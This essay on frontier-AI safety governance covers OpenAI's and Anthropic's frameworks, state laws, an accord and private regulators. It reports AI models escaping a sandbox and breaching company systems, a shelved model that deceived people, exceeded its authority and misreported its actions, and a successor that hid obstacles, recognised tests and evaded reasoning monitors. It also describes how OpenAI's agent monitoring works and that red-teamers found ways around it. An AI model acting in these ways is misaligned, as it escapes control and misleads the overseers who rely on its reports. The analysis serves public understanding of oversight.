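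Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has similar parts but groups its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under its 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The bigger difference dates from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Time reported that the company would now delay only if it thought it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no such condition on its promise to halt.

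Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, object that the framework still lets OpenAI's chief executive release very dangerous models. They are right that it does not bind the company's leaders, who can reject the advisory group's recommendation. But the framework can still change what OpenAI does, as it did in August 2026, even though it guarantees nothing.

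### A model at the Critical threshold

In July 2026, some OpenAI models broke out of the environment meant to isolate them while the company was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models the company meant to release. OpenAI held back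 its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28 under new requirements.

On September 3, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classed as Critical for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released it first to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers access within days, but reserved the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers.

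This was consistent with the framework, under which the halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Reaching the Critical threshold therefore led to a delay and much stronger security, but not a ban. OpenAI also worked out how strict the standard for a Critical model should be at a bad time, when it already had one waiting for release.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had scrapped its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters carried the story the same day. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". She said the model had shown what OpenAI considered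 high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them.

Jain also said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One measured whether it stayed within its authorised limits, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

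Both faults matter more when a model works alone. A user who is watching can stop an assistant that is deleting the wrong files. If the assistant works unattended for six hours and then reports only what went well, the user may not learn about the deletion until someone needs the files.

OpenAI's framework puts deception in a "research category", separate from the three dangers that the company tracks, and sets no threshold for it. The framework requires the safeguards of a High or Critical model to withstand any deception that OpenAI discovers, but it does not specify what counts as passing. OpenAI had separately introduced an alignment test for Astra that could block even internal use. The company therefore had a way to stop a deceptive model, but the public could not tell from the framework how much deception was too much.

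OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), said that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said that extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. The omissions resemble one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released, though they may be much milder. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests, outsiders can't tell how much of that fault OpenAI fixed and how much it decided to accept.

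OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, explains how the company now handles its strongest models at three stages.

| Stage | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Research | Training takes place in isolated environments without internet access |
| Use inside the company | Staff test the model's alignment and closely monitor what it does |
| Public release | Safeguards address both misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model |

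OpenAI automatically stops work on a model in training if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools, because the July incident showed that isolation alone could not contain them.

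These precautions are sensible because a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it. But 35 seconds is useful only if someone has noticed the problem. In August, OpenAI's goal was to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a fast model can do a lot in that time.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't test it. "Worse than its predecessor" could mean that the share of false reports rose from 2% to 2.5%, or to 20%. Outsiders also can't rule out that OpenAI had other reasons for withholding the model, such as the cost of running it, although a company looking for an excuse would be unlikely to say that its product deceives people.

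GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to check because anyone with access can test it and compare the results with OpenAI's system card. However, according to the card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its score is weak evidence of how it behaves in deployment.

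Repeated attempts cause a further problem, similar to publishing the best of many Chatbot Arena scores. Suppose that a model too deceptive to release still has a 10% chance of passing the alignment tests by luck. If a company tests five such models, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept testing candidates until one passed by chance. But a company that rejects one candidate and approves the next should test the second on tasks it did not use on the first, and should report in its system card how many candidates it tested.

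OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces a pilot that gives more access to four outside research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the right to publish.

Earlier work by METR shows how valuable such access can be. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test of the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. No customer could have discovered this by using ChatGPT. However, OpenAI granted the access voluntarily, which gives an assessor who wants to be invited back a reason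 to soften its criticism.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Companies have often released models without giving outsiders even a system card on launch day. Three cases from 2025 show how they explained this.

| Model | Release | Safety report | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | A short model card on April 16 | The first release was "experimental" |
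| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No system card | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | A model card in late August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results |

Google's explanation is weak because the public could use the "experimental" model within days. If a company needs many people to use a model in order to find its faults, those users have even more reason to know what the company has already tested.

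OpenAI had a better argument for reporting less on GPT-4.1, which it said was less capable than o3, a model for which it had published a system card. It put some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a website a month after the launch. Reporting on every minor model in the same depth would take staff time that might be better spent on the strongest ones. But OpenAI also decided what counted as a frontier model, much as employers in New York decide whether the hiring law covers them.

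xAI had the least to offer. Grok 4 was among the strongest models in the world when it came out, and a statement that tests took place, without the results, gives the public nothing to evaluate.

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, all three companies had promised to be more open. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking that promise. Google said that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. Because the promise carried no penalty, nobody had to decide whether Google had broken it.

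### The case for letting companies decide

OpenAI's staff can examine a model in ways that no regulator currently can, using a monitoring system that a government agency could hardly build from outside the company. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). Suspicious cases go to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check what it did with its tools. If they find a likely breach of a critical security limit, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

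A company can also act faster than a legislature. OpenAI changed its training rules within weeks of the July incident, while the authorities that enforce New York's hiring law spent years mostly waiting for complaints.

Reputation also gives AI companies a reason to be careful. A business that lets an AI agent use its email and files will care a great deal whether the agent exceeds its instructions, and may notice if it often does. The business can therefore judge the agent better than an employer can judge the hiring software it buys.

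The best evidence for self-policing is that OpenAI shelved a nearly finished model a few weeks before launch. Even a careless company can promise to be careful, but shelving a model that late is expensive. A company that cared only about appearances could have released it with a warning and a lower score in the system card.

Still, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI already had a leading model in GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than a month, and had a replacement ready by November. Expertise also has limits, since OpenAI underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do and so had not been monitoring it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "For AI, you should expect the unexpected."

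### When delay costs the company that delays

Competition can push a company to release a faulty model even if it would rather wait. Suppose companies A and B each have a new model with the same fault, which would take two months to fix. A company that releases first takes $100 million of business from its rival, but releasing the faulty model costs the company an expected $40 million in lawsuits and lost trust. The table shows what each company gains or loses, in millions of dollars.

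| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −100, B: +60 |
| **A releases** | A: +60, B: −100 | A: −40, B: −40 |

If B waits, A gains $60 million by releasing. If B releases, A loses $40 million by releasing too, but $100 million by waiting. Whatever B does, A is therefore $60 million better off if it releases, and the same is true of B. Both release, and each loses $40 million that it would have kept if both had waited.

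More generally, if $G$ is the business at stake and $h$ is the expected cost of the fault to the company, delay is individually costly whenever

$$G > h$$

This condition does not include harm to the public. Even if the fault also caused $500 million in losses to people who could never recover the money from the companies, neither company's best choice would change.

The condition also helps explain why a company sometimes waits. After the July incident, another failure would have been especially damaging for OpenAI, so $h$ was high. $G$ was probably modest because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have been in OpenAI's commercial interest as well as the responsible choice, and it does not show what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to take its best customers.

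OpenAI slowed down in August, while Anthropic carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but outsiders had no common test for comparing the two companies.

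OpenAI now makes the competition argument itself. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published under the names of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on November 30, calls for shared safety standards. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the document argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and that OpenAI's own pause hurt its competitive position. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time AI passed an agreed level of capability. OpenAI did not specify the first level or how developers would pass the check.

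In the table, both companies would be better off if they agreed to wait. But each would gain $60 million by secretly breaking the agreement, so someone would have to be able to check what both are doing. OpenAI has offered to start with voluntary industry standards, which would help only if they included such checks.

### Rules that a company can change

A company can also change its framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient. When OpenAI published the 2025 version, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These are meaningful conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If two companies have such a clause, one careless release could lead both to lower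 their standards.

In August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. Most of the changes it described were stricter requirements, such as monitoring during training, although the timing looks suspicious. On the day it confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks, and the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which goes well beyond its 2025 rules. OpenAI has to be able to revise its framework to keep it current, but that also lets it loosen the rules just as easily.

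The staff who apply the rules can also change. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Outsiders can't easily settle even a simple dispute about staffing like this one.

A framework binds, at most, the company that wrote it. If five developers hold back a dangerous ability and a sixth releases it in a model that anyone can download, the precautions of the five do much less good.

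### What state laws and the White House Accord add

Three US states have made parts of this system compulsory for large frontier developers, and the federal government has obtained voluntary commitments.

| Rule | What the company must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency services office receives incident reports; the attorney general can sue |
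| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the financial regulator; the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, have an independent audit every year | An outside auditor, as well as the state |
| White House Accord, signed September 29, 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | The auditor that the company hires |

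California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and up to $3 million for later ones. The main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. In the two-company example, neither company would choose to wait unless a penalty added more than $60 million to the expected cost of releasing. These laws therefore work mainly through publicity and the lawsuits that a proven violation could encourage.

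Companies can release a model without approval from any of the three states. California's law requires a company to assess its own risks, write a plan and keep to it, an approach that Clark and Hadfield (2020) call management-based regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The company chooses most of what the plan contains, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could break.

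OpenAI's official framework under the California law is a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28 and said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for practices that go beyond the law. The new document is broader in that it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it counts an incident as severe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower bar than thousands of deaths. But it does not repeat the promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. It says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' views, and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

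Breaking the promise to halt would therefore not clearly violate California's requirement that a company follow its official framework. The state could still act if OpenAI made a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as deception, as it might a false claim about any other product.

SB 53 requires developers to publish their report on a new frontier model by the time they release it, which would have helped with the late reports of 2025. The law does less about models like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as a reportable incident, but not if it does so in an evaluation designed to provoke this behaviour. The exemption is reasonable, because a duty to report every bad test result would discourage testing. But it means OpenAI probably did not have to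 tell California why it shelved the model, and the public must rely on what the company chooses to disclose.

The laws can also miss a capable model because they apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that developers increasingly get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. This gap matters little for OpenAI or Google, whose largest models are well above any threshold, but it may matter for smaller developers.

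Illinois comes closest to independent checking. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could check whether OpenAI ran the tests listed in a system card, which the public cannot do now. But an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework will not learn whether that framework is strict enough.

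The Accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. So the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check. The Accord has no penalty of its own and does not bind developers that have not signed it.

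### Licensed private regulators

While Jack Clark worked at OpenAI, he and Hadfield proposed a system between self-policing and traditional regulation. A government would decide what results AI companies must achieve, and private regulators would work out how to achieve them and check that the companies did. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete for customers. The government would license and supervise the regulators.

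The government might require that an agent like GPT-6.1 Astra exceed its authority in no more than one task in 10,000. A private regulator would then design the tests, inspect the company's monitoring and decide whether the model passed. To be reasonably sure that the model met this standard, the regulator would need to test it on about 30,000 realistic tasks without it ever exceeding its authority. The company would no longer choose the threshold or judge the result, and the government would not have to employ enough specialists to run every test itself.

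Private regulators could probably pay enough to attract people who understand frontier models, which state agencies can rarely do. They could also try new methods without waiting for the law to change. Both are advantages in a field where OpenAI rewrote its rules for training within a few weeks.

The main danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield discuss two warnings from other industries, the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They are more hopeful about the private bodies that certify medical devices. But one of those bodies, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French manufacturer PIP, which had secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

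Frontier AI adds a difficulty because regulators would have so few clients. If three regulators share six companies equally, each has two clients, so a regulator that fails one company's model risks losing half its revenue to a more lenient rival. The government could reduce this pressure by assigning companies to regulators and paying the regulators from a common fund. Regulators could then refuse a release with much less risk to their revenue, but this would also remove some of the competition that Clark and Hadfield rely on to produce better methods.
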